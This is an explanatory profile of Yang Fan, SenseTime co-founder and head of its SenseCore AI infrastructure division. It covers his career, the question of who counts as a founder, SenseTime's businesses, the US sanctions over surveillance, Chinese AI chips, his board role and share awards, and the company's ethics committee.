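# Yang Fan, co-founder and vice president of SenseTime

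## Who is Yang Fan, and how did he come to co-found SenseTime?

Yang Fan (杨帆) is an engineer who co-founded SenseTime, a Chinese artificial intelligence company that began in 2014 with software for recognising faces and objects in images. SenseTime's *Corporate Governance* web page lists him as a vice president, an executive director (a board member who also helps manage the company) and president of the SenseCore Business Group. This division builds and sells SenseTime's AI infrastructure, which includes the data centres, chips and software used to train and run AI models.

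### Tsinghua and Microsoft

Yang studied electronic engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He received his bachelor's degree in July 2003 and his master's in July 2006, according to SenseTime's *Proposed Appointment of Executive Directors and Re-election of the Retiring Directors* (2025), the circular in which the company asked shareholders to elect him to the board. He is now a candidate for an engineering doctorate in Tsinghua's Innovation Leadership Program.

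He joined Microsoft (China) Co., Ltd. in the month he finished his master's degree and worked there as a "research software development engineer" for a little over eight years, until November 2014. The chapter *Directors and Senior Management* in SenseTime's December 2021 listing prospectus gives the same employer, title and dates. SenseTime's directors accept legal responsibility for the accuracy of the circular, so its dates carry more weight than those on a web page. But SenseTime wrote both documents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation by Tsinghua or Microsoft.

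Yang may have worked at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, but this is unconfirmed. The word "research" in his title would fit a job in a laboratory, where engineers turn researchers' ideas into working software, but SenseTime names only his legal employer, not his team or product. Yang Fan is also a common name, so a Fan Yang on a Microsoft Research Asia paper may not be him.

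Bloomberg reporters Chan and Cheng (2023) write in *China 'AI dragon' SenseTime plunges* that Tang Xiao'ou, the professor who started SenseTime, had spent a few years at Microsoft Research Asia. He was there from 2005 to 2008, so he and Yang both worked for Microsoft in China for about two years. That overlap may explain how Yang, an engineer with no recorded link to Tang's university, joined his start-up, but this is an inference from the dates. In its biographies of Yang, SenseTime does not explain how the two men met.

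### A company out of a university laboratory

Tang taught information engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where he had set up the Multimedia Lab in 2001. He worked on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from pictures and video, such as whose face is shown, what objects are present, and where one object ends and another begins. By 2014 deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns from large numbers of examples, had made computer vision far more accurate. That year Tang led work on the first face recognition system to beat human accuracy on a benchmark test.

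SenseTime's parent company was established in the Cayman Islands on 15 October 2014, followed by subsidiaries in Hong Kong on 30 October and Beijing on 14 November, according to the prospectus chapter *History and Corporate Structure*. CUHK calls the company "CUHK-bred" in *SenseTime*, an article on its innovations.

Xu Bing, another co-founder, described the business to students at Fudan University in Shanghai on 21 March 2015. VALSE's *SenseTime 徐冰:计算机视觉的发展与应用* (2015), a post on a Chinese forum for computer vision researchers, contains a partial transcript. He listed techniques including face recognition, object recognition, image enhancement and crowd monitoring. He said the company's core business was to develop these techniques and package them as software development kits, bundles of ready-made code that other firms could build into their own products. He called 2014 the year computer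 vision took off. Training a model takes many images, which had been hard to get a few years earlier, but now everyone carried a phone with a camera, and parallel computing had supplied the processing power.

Xu Bing gave the talk at an event for a student start-up competition named after the investment firm IDG. Two months later, on 26 May 2015, SenseTime signed its first funding agreement, which raised US$11 million at an implied valuation of US$206 million. Two IDG funds still held most of the shares from that round when SenseTime went public. Yang had left Microsoft half a year before the agreement, when SenseTime had not yet completed a funding round.

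SenseTime grew quickly, and by mid-2021 it had more than 5,000 employees, about two-thirds of them scientists and engineers, and over 2,400 customers, according to *Business*, a chapter of its draft listing document. It sold software to businesses, city governments, phone and app makers, and car companies, and 119 cities used its urban management platform. Revenue reached RMB3.45 billion in 2020, according to *China AI player SenseTime files for Hong Kong IPO* in the private equity trade publication AVCJ. The company also made a net loss of RMB12.2 billion that year, mostly because of accounting losses on its preferred shares. It listed in Hong Kong on 30 December 2021, two years after the US government blacklisted it over alleged human rights violations in Xinjiang, which SenseTime denies. In 2023 it shifted its focus from face recognition to generative AI, which produces text and images.

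### An engineer among academics

Tang brought scientific expertise and a reputation that few in the field could match. He had a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had taught at CUHK since 1998 and had won the best paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2009. He designed the company's research strategy and managed its partnerships with universities, and he never stopped teaching. Staff all called him "Teacher Tang", according to Yu Taoran's tribute in the newspaper *Jiefang Daily*, which appears on SenseTime's press coverage page, *媒体报道*.

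Wang Xiaogang, Tang's brother-in-law, was another CUHK professor with an MIT doctorate. He supervised the company's researchers while keeping his professorship. The South China Morning Post, which interviewed him, reports that he founded the company with "his academic peers".

Xu Li, the chief executive, had more industry experience. He earned his doctorate at CUHK in 2010 with research on computer vision and computational imaging, and stayed as a postdoctoral fellow until 2013. He then became a research scientist at Lenovo. At SenseTime he took on strategy, business development and daily operations. Xu Bing, the youngest of the group, had been a doctoral candidate in Tang's laboratory since 2012 and handled fundraising and strategic investment.

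Lin Dahua's early role in SenseTime is harder to establish. He too had an MIT doctorate, and after two years at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, he joined CUHK as an assistant professor in August 2014, two months before the company was founded. He is now SenseTime's chief scientist and directs research on AI infrastructure and large models. The company's biography of him covers his current duties and academic career, but not what he did for the firm in 2014.

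All five men had studied or taught at CUHK. Yang had done neither and had no academic career. He had spent eight years in software engineering at a large company.

Xu Bing's account of the business suggests that such a person would have been useful for turning laboratory methods into products. Before a company can make money from a face recognition method, somebody has to turn it into code that runs reliably on a customer's phone or server, with an interface that the customer's programmers can use. A reasonable guess is that Yang did some of this work in the first months. SenseTime lists him as vice president from November 2014 and describes his responsibilities in 2021 as "strategic planning and corporate development", which is management rather than engineering. The company also credits him with building up several of its businesses, but gives no dates. He left Microsoft in the same month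 that the Beijing subsidiary was registered, but his official biographies don't connect the two events.

### Who counts as a founder

Many short accounts of SenseTime name two founders, Tang and Xu Li. Chan and Cheng do so in describing how the company began, but elsewhere in their article they refer to Tang and "his three co-founders". SenseTime calls only Tang a "founder" and uses "co-founder" for the others. The table gives each man's title in the 2021 prospectus, along with two other possible tests of who founded the company: when he formally joined, and whether he received Class A shares, which carry ten votes each on most matters.

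| Person | Title in the 2021 prospectus | Joined the group | Class A shares at listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Xiao'ou | Founder | October 2014 | Yes |
| Xu Bing | Co-founder | October 2014 | Yes |
| Yang Fan | Co-founder | December 2014 | No |
| Xu Li | Co-founder | March 2015 | Yes |
| Wang Xiaogang | Co-founder | October 2016 | Yes |

The formal joining dates support describing Yang as a co-founder. He was on the staff within about two months of incorporation, before Xu Li had left Lenovo and almost two years before Wang's official start. (The prospectus lists him as joining in December 2014 but as vice president from November, a small inconsistency that SenseTime does not explain.) But the dates alone are weak evidence. Nobody disputes that Xu Li and Wang were founders, so people were evidently involved in the company before they formally joined, and the same could be true of Yang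 while he was still at Microsoft.

However, only Tang, Xu Li, Wang and Xu Bing received Class A shares, which carry control of the company. SenseTime credits its growth to the leadership of the same four men and does not include Yang. His shares carry one vote each, and he holds them through SenseTalent, the vehicle for the company's employee share plans. SenseTime also attributes its founding to Tang and "other core members of the lab", a description that does not fit Yang, who had spent the previous eight years at Microsoft.

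Outside the company, AVCJ supports his claim. In August 2021 it reported that Tang formed SenseTime with two doctoral students, Xu Li and Xu Bing, and with "Fan Yang, formerly a software development engineer at Microsoft". This evidence is useful but not strong. The article appeared when SenseTime filed for its listing and takes its financial figures from the prospectus. It also wrongly describes Xu Li as a doctoral student, when he had finished his doctorate almost four years before the company began, and it omits Wang. Still, its list of founders differs from the company's, which suggests that the reporter did not simply copy it.

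It is therefore fair to call Yang a co-founder if the title means a member of the small team that built the company from its first months. There is much less evidence that he conceived the company, or that he ever shared control of it with the four holders of Class A stock. SenseTime has also used the title fairly freely, and now calls Lin a co-founder too. Lin does not appear in the 2021 chapter that the table comes from, but that chapter covers only directors and senior managers, so his absence does not show that the company gave him the title later.

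Tang died on 15 December 2023, aged 55, after an illness. Chan and Cheng reported that SenseTime's shares fell by as much as 18% on the next trading day and closed 11% down. Investors were already nervous because growth had slowed and the short-seller Grizzly Research had accused the company of inflating its revenue, which SenseTime denied. Tang had owned about 21% of the company, and Willer Chen, an analyst at the brokerage Forsyth Barr Asia, warned that the voting power of the other founders and directors might change.

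SenseTime told investors that Tang's death should have no material impact on the company, but the balance of votes shifted. At the listing, Tang held about 6.9 billion of the roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares. By May 2025, according to SenseTime, about 614 million Class A shares remained, held by Xu Li, Wang and Xu Bing. Yang joined the board the following month, as Xu Bing left it.

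## What businesses has he run at SenseTime?

In SenseTime's early years, Yang helped build businesses that sold face recognition and image software. He later moved to computing infrastructure and now runs the division that sells it. SenseTime credits him with a "pivotal role" in making identity verification and entertainment commercially successful, but it lists no title for him in those businesses other than vice president.

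### Identity verification

A face-based identity check tests whether the person in front of a camera matches the photo on an identity document. Companies need it when a customer opens an account by phone and no clerk can compare the two. China Mobile used SenseTime's software to register subscribers under their real names, according to TMTPost's early profile of the company, *SenseTime, The Unsung Hero Behind Various Face Recognition Applications in China*. JD Finance and China Merchants Bank were also customers.

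The current product combines three main functions, according to SenseTime's *SenseFoundry Enterprise ID*. It reads the customer's details from a photo of an identity card or passport. It checks that the camera is filming a live person and not a printed photo, a mask or a video on a screen, sometimes by asking the customer to blink or nod. It also compares the live face with the photo on the document.

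To compare the faces, systems of this kind usually use a neural network to turn each one into a list of numbers, and accept the match if the lists are close enough. Loosening the threshold for a match turns away fewer genuine customers but lets in more impostors. SenseTime advertises 99.9% accuracy but does not give the two error rates separately, so it is hard to tell from that figure how often an impostor would get through.

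The same product can search for one face in a database of more than ten million. SenseTime markets this feature for "blacklist monitoring" and for recognising important customers. It raises harder privacy questions, because people in the database may not know that the system is being used to identify them.

### Entertainment

SenseTime's entertainment software located and tracked points on a face, so that an app could keep a cartoon mask or other effect in place as the user moved. Xinmin Weekly (2019) reported that the selfie app Faceu used the software. TMTPost also lists the short-video app Xiaokaxiu, the photo app Meitu and the live-streaming site Panda TV among SenseTime's partners.

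Phone makers bought related software. OPPO and Xiaomi phones used SenseTime's technology, which could blur portrait backgrounds and sort photo albums by the people in them. In an August 2020 company document, SenseTime (2020) also named vivo and Lenovo as customers and listed face unlocking and "beautification" among the functions it sold to phone makers.

SenseTime sold these products to app and phone companies, not to the public. It charged them for the software and also took a commission based on how many people used their products.

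There is little evidence to test SenseTime's claim that Yang helped make these businesses commercially successful. They had well-known customers, but TMTPost's profile quotes Xu Li and does not mention Yang. Their profits are also unclear. Xinmin Weekly reported that SenseTime announced in 2017 that it was profitable, but SenseTime now describes its profit in the first half of 2026 as its "first-ever".

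### Surveillance allegations and US sanctions

SenseTime also sold face recognition software to governments. Lord (2019) writes in *Retail Revolution* that by 2019 its customers ranged from smartphone makers to police stations. In 2017 it set up a "smart policing" company with Leon, a surveillance supplier in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. SenseTime sold its stake in 2019. In April that year, The New York Times reported that SenseTime's software had helped develop face recognition systems that Chinese authorities directed largely at Uyghurs.

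In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to sell it US technology. On 10 December 2021, the day SenseTime was due to price its shares for its Hong Kong listing, the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. SenseTime postponed the offering and relaunched it ten days later. In December 2024 the US Defense Department labelled it a "Chinese military company".

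SenseTime denies the allegations and said in 2021 that it had been caught up in geopolitical disputes. In 2018, Wang Xiaogang told Nikkei, "We are not a surveillance company," as quoted in Biometric Update's *SenseTime plans to expand AI applications into auto, medical, smartphone, smart city*.

These US measures target the company, not Yang personally. SenseTime does not connect him with its police or city contracts, although he was a vice president throughout this period. How much say he had in those contracts is unknown.

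### The move into computing infrastructure

SenseTime needed a lot of computing power to train its own models. A company representative told China Daily that it built its own linked machines because it could not find enough on the market. The newspaper reported that SenseTime had spent billions of yuan a year on SenseCore since 2018, including RMB5.6 billion on the first phase of a data centre in Shanghai's Lin-gang area, but SenseTime says it began developing SenseCore in 2019.

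SenseTime credits Yang with leading the planning and construction of its AI computing centres, but does not say when. The Lin-gang centre opened in January 2022. Biometric Update's *SenseTime opens massive AI data center, aligns with Beijing's vision* reports that the company intended from the start to offer the centre's capacity to customers as well as its own researchers.

Yang made the case for this business at a technology summit in Beijing on 17 May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. According to a summary by SenseTime (2022), he argued that AI could solve problems in many industries, but that a separate model for each one was too expensive. The cost of each application would fall if many users shared large models and the machines that trained them. He said ordinary cloud services were poorly suited to this role because their designers had given more weight to storage, while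 AI mostly needs calculation and specialised chips.

The economic argument is sound as far as it goes, since a large computing centre costs much the same whether it is busy or idle. Some of the numbers are weaker. The summary puts the growth of AI models since 2014 at 300,000 to 400,000 times, or a doubling every three months, but that much growth over eight years is a doubling about every five months. It also suggests that ten times as much data might produce a hundred times the capability or more, but research on how models improve with scale has generally found diminishing returns.

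SenseTime's summary also described SenseCore as delivering 3,740 petaFLOPS (quadrillion calculations a second) and called it the largest general AI infrastructure in China. The 3,740 figure was the Lin-gang centre's designed peak. Two months later, the company expected just over 2,000 petaFLOPS to be available within the year, according to SenseTime's *Gong Zheng, Deputy Secretary of the Shanghai Municipal Party Committee* (2022), its account of a visit by the city's mayor.

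Yang's title at the summit was co-founder and vice president. By SenseTime's technology day in April 2025, ijiwei, a Chinese semiconductor news site, was quoting him as president of the SenseCore Business Group. He probably took that post between the two events, but he may already have held it at the summit, since he is still also a vice president.

### How SenseCore works

SenseCore starts with data centers that can power and cool thousands of chips. Electricity is a large cost, so SenseTime uses software to forecast demand and to shift work or draw on batteries when power is expensive. The company estimates that this system, developed with the battery maker CATL, will cut electricity costs by 7%.

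Inside the buildings, fast networks link AI chips so that many can work on one model. Scheduling software assigns each job to machines. SenseCore schedules work across a national network with sites in cities including Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Chongqing, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime achieving more quantum AI leaps* (2024).

Training software splits a model's calculations among the chips and combines the results. All the machines must finish each step before any can start the next, so one slow machine can delay the whole cluster without producing an error message. SenseCore's engineers monitor network traffic to find slow machines, and the system replaces faulty ones with spares and restarts the job, according to DoNews' *拿下近半市场，中国AI新云的国产异构之路* (2026), which is based largely on interviews with SenseCore managers.

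Customers can rent this computing power or pay for finished services. They can take an open-source model such as DeepSeek, adjust it with their own data and run it on SenseCore. SenseTime's customers include research institutes, internet companies, robotics firms and start-ups that build large models. Since the spring of 2026 it has also supplied leading model developers with tokens in bulk. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes.

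SenseCore's capacity has grown quickly since the Lin-gang centre opened. The first figure below is from SenseTime's *2021年報* (2022), its annual report for 2021, and the last is from its *Annual Report 2025*. The August 2024 figure is from Huatai Research's *AI 2.0 领军，“1+X”聚焦生成式 AI* (2025), a stockbroker's report.

| Date | PetaFLOPS | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 1,170 | 23 clusters in use | SenseTime |
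| May 2024 | Over 12,000 | SenseCore's total | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| August 2024 | 20,000 | All capacity under SenseCore's management | Huatai Research |
| Early 2026 | 40,400 | Capacity in operation, using 16-bit numbers | SenseTime |

These figures are not fully comparable. A chip performs more calculations a second when it uses less precise numbers, and only the last figure has a stated precision. In 2024 SenseTime also began running more equipment for other owners, which adds capacity that it doesn't have to buy. Huatai Research put the peak capacity of SenseTime's own Lin-gang centre at 9,400 petaFLOPS, less than half the capacity SenseCore managed in August 2024.

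In April 2025 Yang told the South China Morning Post that he expected capacity to grow by up to triple-digit percentages a year for two years, so it might at least double each year. It roughly doubled in the year and a half from August 2024 to early 2026, a little slower than the top of his range.

### Why Chinese chips became central

Most AI developers prefer chips from the American company Nvidia, partly because so much AI software already runs on them. SenseTime's place on the Entity List made American technology harder to buy, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. By October 2024, SenseTime had told Nikkei Asia that it was moving towards Chinese chips and that its Shanghai data centre had some from Huawei and Biren.

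China now has many such chips, but DoNews reports that customers used only about 37% of the country's AI computing supply in 2025. Each chipmaker has its own software, so engineers may have to adapt every model to every chip. SenseCore works with more than 20 types of Chinese AI chip. It runs a "Computing Power Mall" with suppliers including Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon, and customers there can combine different kinds of chip.

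Training on a mix of chips is difficult because the chips work at different speeds and their makers use different methods to pass data between them. SenseCore's software gives each type a suitable share of the work and translates the communication between them. Ijiwei reported that SenseCore and a large customer had trained on a mixed cluster of 5,000 Chinese chips for a month with 80% utilisation, but did not explain how SenseTime calculated that figure. On a different measure, SenseTime says its mixed training is up to 95% as efficient as training on one type of chip.

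The work divides more naturally when a finished model answers a question. The model first processes the whole question at once, a stage called prefill, which needs a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer token by token, a stage called decode, which depends more on how fast the chip moves data in and out of memory. SenseCore runs prefill on Chinese chips that offer cheap calculation, and decode on high-end chips with faster memory.

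The prefill chips must send their intermediate results across the network to the decode chips. SenseCore's engineers once found network switches raising repeated alarms because several machines were sending these results to the same place at once. They responded by reusing stored results, upgrading the network and controlling the traffic.

In one type of work, Chinese chips handle prefill for about 99% of requests, while the longest requests still need high-end chips. Xuan Shanming, SenseCore's chief technology officer, told DoNews that this could let a high-end chip produce two or three times as many tokens.

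### His forecast for Chinese AI hardware

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, Yang predicted that China would rebuild the whole upstream hardware ecosystem behind AI over the next five years, according to Sina's *WAIC｜商汤大装置杨帆：未来5年，AI 基础设施生态系统将重构* (2026). He expects the change to extend well beyond the main AI processors to the other components and equipment that AI data centres depend on.

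He made a similar argument in Securities Times' *商汤大装置杨帆：国产AI基础设施规模化商用的窗口期已全面到来*, published the next day. He said the time had come for large-scale commercial use of Chinese AI infrastructure, because demand for tokens was soaring, industry was adopting AI faster and Chinese chips were maturing. At the same event, SenseTime and nearly 20 partners, including Huawei's Ascend chip business, Cambricon and Moore Threads, launched a "Galaxy Plan". They plan to build five clusters of about 10,000 Chinese chips each and a centre for producing and selling tokens.

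SenseTime presented three main figures alongside the forecast, and both news outlets reported them.

The first is a relative increase of between 85% and 152% in "model FLOPs utilisation" on mainstream Chinese chips. This is the share of a chip's theoretical computing power that goes into running the model rather than waiting for data or other overhead. A chip that started at 20%, for example, would have reached between 37% and 50%. SenseTime did not give the starting point, so the final level is unknown.

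SenseTime also said that SenseCore's mixed system had 1.25 times the cost-performance of Nvidia's H series, which means a quarter more output for the same money when running models. But the H series includes both powerful chips and weaker versions made for China, and neither report gives the chip model or price that SenseTime used. Because the figure is for a mixed system, it also doesn't show that a Chinese chip alone is better value than an Nvidia one.

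The third figure, 2.42 trillion tokens a day, is the amount of text and other data that SenseCore's model services handle. It doesn't measure the quality of the answers or the profit on them. SenseTime expected the figure to reach 10 trillion in the fourth quarter, about 25 times the level at the start of the year. By late October it had reached 6 trillion, according to DoNews.

All three figures come from SenseTime, and DoNews attributes the chip utilisation figure to Yang himself. They support his narrower claim that better software can get more work out of Chinese chips. They are much weaker evidence for his forecast of a new hardware ecosystem within five years, which also depends on Chinese factories and component makers that SenseTime does not control. Yang also has a commercial interest in that forecast, since his division sells the software that makes such chips easier to use.

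According to SenseTime, he argued in a speech in Guangzhou later in 2026 that the token economy should move from charging for consumption to charging for the value of the results.

### SenseCore in SenseTime's 2025 results

SenseTime's revenue rose 32.9% in 2025 to a record RMB5.01 billion. Generative AI brought in RMB3.63 billion, up 51%, and computer vision brought in RMB1.08 billion. SenseTime discusses SenseCore as part of its generative AI business and does not publish separate revenue or profit for it, so outsiders cannot tell how much money Yang's division makes.

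The cost of operating AI data centres rose from RMB125 million to RMB329 million, which gives some idea of the business's growth. SenseTime's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, fell from 42.9% to 41.0%. The company blamed this mainly on the growth of its data centre business, where margins had also fallen slightly. SenseCore therefore seems to have helped raise revenue while slightly reducing the profit on each yuan of sales.

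The company's net loss fell by RMB2.52 billion, from RMB4.31 billion to RMB1.78 billion. More than half of the reduction came from an increase in "other gains", which in 2025 were mostly from disposals of subsidiaries and associates. Lower spending on staff and fewer write-downs of unpaid bills also helped.

SenseTime also cites market research on SenseCore by Frost & Sullivan and LeadLeo, which ranked it among the top four providers of full-stack AI cloud services in China in the first half of 2025. A year later, the two firms estimated its share of the country's "Neocloud" market at nearly 50%. That category covers only cloud companies built around AI, not the general cloud providers that compete for many of the same customers.

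## What authority does he hold in the company and outside it?

Yang runs SenseCore, SenseTime's AI infrastructure business, and has been a voting member of the company's board since 26 June 2025. Outside SenseTime, he mostly gives advice as a member of expert panels for government bodies and a stock exchange. He also chairs an industry alliance.

### A seat on the board

Shareholders elected Yang and Wang Zheng, the chief financial officer, as executive directors at the 2025 annual meeting. Yang received 99.99% of the votes, according to SenseTime's *Poll Results of the Resolutions Proposed at the Annual General Meeting* (2025). He would have won without the ten-vote shares of Xu Li and Wang Xiaogang, which supplied about 31% of the votes cast, because holders of ordinary one-vote shares backed him by almost the same margin. Holders of about a third of the company's shares voted. Every director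 on the ballot won more than 99.7%, so Yang's margin is weak evidence of special standing with investors.

Xu Bing left the board at the end of the same meeting. SenseTime told shareholders that he had no disagreement with the board and would concentrate on its newer businesses, as head of AI chips. Under Hong Kong's listing rules, his departure ended the extra votes on his Class A shares. Two executives joined the board as he left, so executives went from four of eight directors to five of nine. The others are three independent directors and one non-executive director.

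The board decides on strategy, budgets, major transactions and the appointment of directors, and leaves daily operations to Xu Li and his managers. Yang attended all five board meetings held between his election and the end of 2025. As a director, he helps oversee a management team that he belongs to and his boss, Xu, leads. Xu is both chairman and chief executive, although Hong Kong's corporate governance code recommends separating the two roles. SenseTime argues that combining them makes leadership more consistent and decisions faster.

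Yang belongs to the company's executive committee, along with the other four executive directors. He is not on any of the board's four committees, which deal with audit, pay, nominations and corporate governance.

His board seat gives him a say in decisions that affect his own division. SenseTime sold new shares twice in the second half of 2025 and raised about HK$5.6 billion after costs. It set aside 30% of each sum, about HK$1.7 billion in all, for its core business, which includes expanding SenseCore. Because he runs the infrastructure, he can tell the board what new machines cost and how quickly customers will use their capacity. He also has an interest in securing the money for his division. SenseTime does not publish how individual directors vote, so his influence on these decisions is unknown.

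He appears to have kept both his board seat and his SenseCore post since then, because SenseTime lists them on an investor page that also includes the notice of its August 2026 results.

### Contract, pay and shares

Yang's contract as a director runs for three years from 26 June 2025, and either side can end it with three months' notice. He must stand for re-election at least once every three years. He receives no director's fee, but SenseTime pays him a salary and benefits as an employee, plus a discretionary bonus. In 2025 its six senior managers, including Yang, each received between HK$0.5 million and HK$8.5 million, counting share-based pay.

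When he joined the board, he had an interest in 39,002,779 Class B shares, or 0.11% of the company. About a quarter of these were options, which let him buy shares at a fixed price of roughly HK$0.78. At the early September 2025 share price, the interest was worth about HK$75 million, before the cost of using the options. It gives him very little voting power. Even if he could vote all the shares, he would have about 0.09% of the votes, and the rules of SenseTime's older share plans generally stop employees from voting shares that the plans hold for them. At the end of 2025, Xu Li controlled 7.6% of the votes and Wang Xiaogang 5.7%.

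Within ten weeks, on 4 September 2025, the board proposed a much larger award of 1.36 billion restricted share units to its five executive directors, according to SenseTime's *Conditional Grant of Share Awards Under the 2022 RSU Scheme* (2025). Each unit is a promise of one share, or its value in cash, if the recipient meets certain conditions. Xu Li was to receive 600 million units, Yang, Wang Xiaogang and Lin Dahua 200 million each, and Wang Zheng 160 million.

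Yang's units were worth HK$384 million at that day's closing price of HK$1.92, and he pays nothing for them. They vest, or become his, every six months between 2026 and 2031, starting at least a year after the grant. If they all vest, his interest will grow about sixfold, to 239 million shares. Vesting depends on the company and its divisions meeting performance targets, which the board sets at its "absolute discretion". SenseTime can take shares back if, for example, he commits a crime, breaks a non-competition agreement or seriously breaches company policy.

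SenseTime said it made the awards because of worldwide competition for AI talent and because its executives held small stakes compared with those at other technology companies. It also said it had given executive directors no shares for that role since the 2021 listing. This last argument is weak for Yang, who had been a director for only ten weeks and had received share options as a manager between 2020 and 2022. The argument about small stakes fits him better, as he owned far less of the company than Xu Li or Wang Xiaogang.

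The five recipients abstained when the board voted on the awards because they had a personal interest in them. The awards also needed shareholder approval, and the recipients and several connected shareholders, who together held 30% of the votes, could not vote in favour. SenseTime's *Bad Weather Arrangement for the Extraordinary General Meeting* (2025) moved the meeting from 23 to 29 September because of a typhoon. Shareholders approved the awards on the new date. The share price had risen by then, and Yang's units were worth about HK$524 million. None of these units had vested by the end of 2025.

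### The ethics committee

SenseTime set up its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020 to oversee ethical review of its products. According to a company white paper from September 2022, Yang was a member and Zhang Wang, another vice president, was the chair. The committee then had four members from inside SenseTime and two from outside, and it answered to the board.

In the white paper, Yang argues that companies should think and act ahead on governance and compliance. This is practical, since changing a design costs less than withdrawing a finished product. But the principle is too general to settle what a company should do about a product that is legal and profitable but likely to harm people, which is where an ethics committee matters most.

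The committee now has three levels, according to *商汤科技AI伦理与治理*, a brochure it issued in December 2025. Executives and outside experts make the main decisions and set policy, a secretariat handles daily work, and specialist groups carry out research and projects.

SenseTime introduced its system of risk grades in 2022. Reviewers grade each product from E0 (no risk) to E4 (prohibited), considering how it could affect safety, individual rights, fair markets, the public and the environment.

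The table applies the scale to different versions of a camera system for a shopping centre. The right-hand column is only an illustration, because SenseTime's brochure gives no examples of graded products.

| Grade | What SenseTime does | Illustrative version of the product |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Finds no ethical risk | Warns staff when a camera lens is dirty |
| E1 | Reviews it before release | Counts visitors without storing their images |
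| E2 | Reviews it before release and checks some products again after sale | Opens staff doors for employees who have registered their faces |
| E3 | Reviews it before release and checks every product again after sale | Compares every shopper's face with a list of suspected thieves |
| E4 | Requires the team to redesign or abandon it | Labels passers-by according to their ethnicity |

A team that wanted to build the version that looks for suspected thieves would first open a review request on an internal platform and answer a checklist about the design. The ethics reviewers would then set the grade, in this case E3, and tell the team what evidence it must supply during development. They might ask how often the system mistakes an innocent shopper for a suspect, whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of people, and how someone could get off the list.

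Before release, the team would submit that evidence. If the reviewers found a problem, such as a high error rate for older people, the team would have to fix it and apply again. After the sale, the reviewers would check the product in use, and the team might have to arrange interviews with the customer and its users. This last step matters because a shop could add people to the list for reasons the designers never intended.

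SenseTime says it can reject a proposal, halt a project during development or stop a product already on the market. The brochure has pages of awards and partnerships but doesn't give the number of products SenseTime has rejected or withdrawn, so outsiders cannot tell how often it uses these powers. The company plans to publish reports on its ethics reviews in 2026 or 2027, which could help.

SenseTime reports that in January 2025 its ethics committee passed a pilot certification that China's science ministry and market regulator had launched together. The certification covers the committee's management system. A company can follow a sound procedure and still approve a harmful product, so the certificate is limited evidence about the committee's decisions.

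### A business head as an ethics reviewer

Someone like Yang can be useful on an ethics committee because he knows how the products work and which changes are practical. He can also assign engineers to fix a problem, and his staff may accept a refusal more readily if their own manager took part in the decision. A committee made up only of lawyers and academics might miss technical risks, or learn of a project only when it was almost finished.

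Yang also has a clear conflict of interest, because a division head wants products to reach customers and a strict review can delay or prevent a sale. Since September 2025 he has had a larger personal stake, because his share units depend partly on how the company and its divisions perform. The 2022 committee had four inside members and two outside ones, so if it decided by simple majority, it could approve a product even when both outsiders objected.

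Yang may have had to judge products like those he was responsible for selling in earlier jobs. In its circular on the share awards, SenseTime lists "intelligent video analysis" among the businesses he had run, along with AI chips for data centres and AI for education. Video analysis software finds people, vehicles or events in camera footage. It has ordinary uses in shops and factories, but the surveillance allegations against SenseTime also involve this kind of technology. The company gives no dates or customers for his time in that business, so this does not connect him with any particular contract.

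Having members withdraw when the committee reviews their own division's products would be a simple safeguard. SenseTime did this for the share awards, when the five directors abstained. The committee has a charter and a policy on outside members, which SenseTime says protects the independence of its decisions, but the brochure does not mention a rule on withdrawing.

SenseTime's review process grades products that the company designs, so it does not fully cover SenseCore. A customer who rents SenseCore's machines can train its own model, and SenseTime may know little about what that model will do. The company has extended its ethical requirements to suppliers through a code of conduct, but the brochure describes no similar code for customers who rent computing power.

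The evidence confirms Yang's membership of the committee only in 2022, and it is unclear whether he is still a member. The December 2025 brochure names Zhang as chair but does not list the other members. SenseTime's circular of September 2025 includes "ethical governance" among the management functions in which Yang has "successively served". That suggests a past role, but the circular gives no end date and does not mention the committee. His biography in SenseTime's annual report for 2025 does not mention the committee either. If he is still a member, he now also sits on the board to which the committee answered in 2022.

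### Advisory posts outside the company

Yang's outside posts bring him into contact with government, but most give him no power to make decisions. His biography in the annual report lists the first five posts in the table.

| Body | Yang's role | Dates | Type of role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen Stock Exchange | Industry expert | Since June 2020 | Advisory |
| Science ministry's programme of AI social experiments | Member of the expert group | Since October 2020 | Advisory |
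| Shanghai's national AI pilot zone | Consultant to the governance working group | Since July 2021 | Advisory |
| National testing centre for voice and image recognition products | Member of the expert committee | January 2022 to January 2024 | Advisory |
| Industry ministry's Education and Examination Centre | Member of the expert pool | Since June 2022 | Advisory |
| Artificial Intelligence Computing Power Industry Ecological Alliance (ICPA) | Co-founder and chair | Not given in the annual report | Leadership of an industry group |

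His science ministry post is the closest to national AI policy. Researchers use social experiments of this kind to study how introducing AI in places such as schools, hospitals and local government affects people and institutions. They might, for example, compare schools that adopt an AI tutor with similar schools that do not. An engineer on the expert group can explain what the technology does and suggest what to measure, but the ministry decides what to do with the findings.

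Yang belongs to the expert pool of the industry ministry's Education and Examination Centre, which deals with training and professional examinations. Experts in such a pool can help decide what an AI engineer should know, but the post gives him no role in regulating companies.

Stock exchanges consult industry experts when their own staff need help understanding a company's technology. An expert might explain whether a chip designer's product is really new or whether its sales forecast is plausible, but the exchange decides whether to list the company. An adviser could have a conflict of interest if the applicant were a competitor, supplier or customer of his employer. This could easily happen to Yang, because SenseCore buys from or works with many Chinese chip companies, but there is no evidence that it has.

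Yang's role at the testing centre raised a similar issue. The centre checks the quality of voice and image recognition products, and SenseTime was a major seller in that market. Companies like SenseTime have much of the expertise needed to design good tests, but they also benefit from tests that suit their own products. Yang's term at the centre ended in January 2024.

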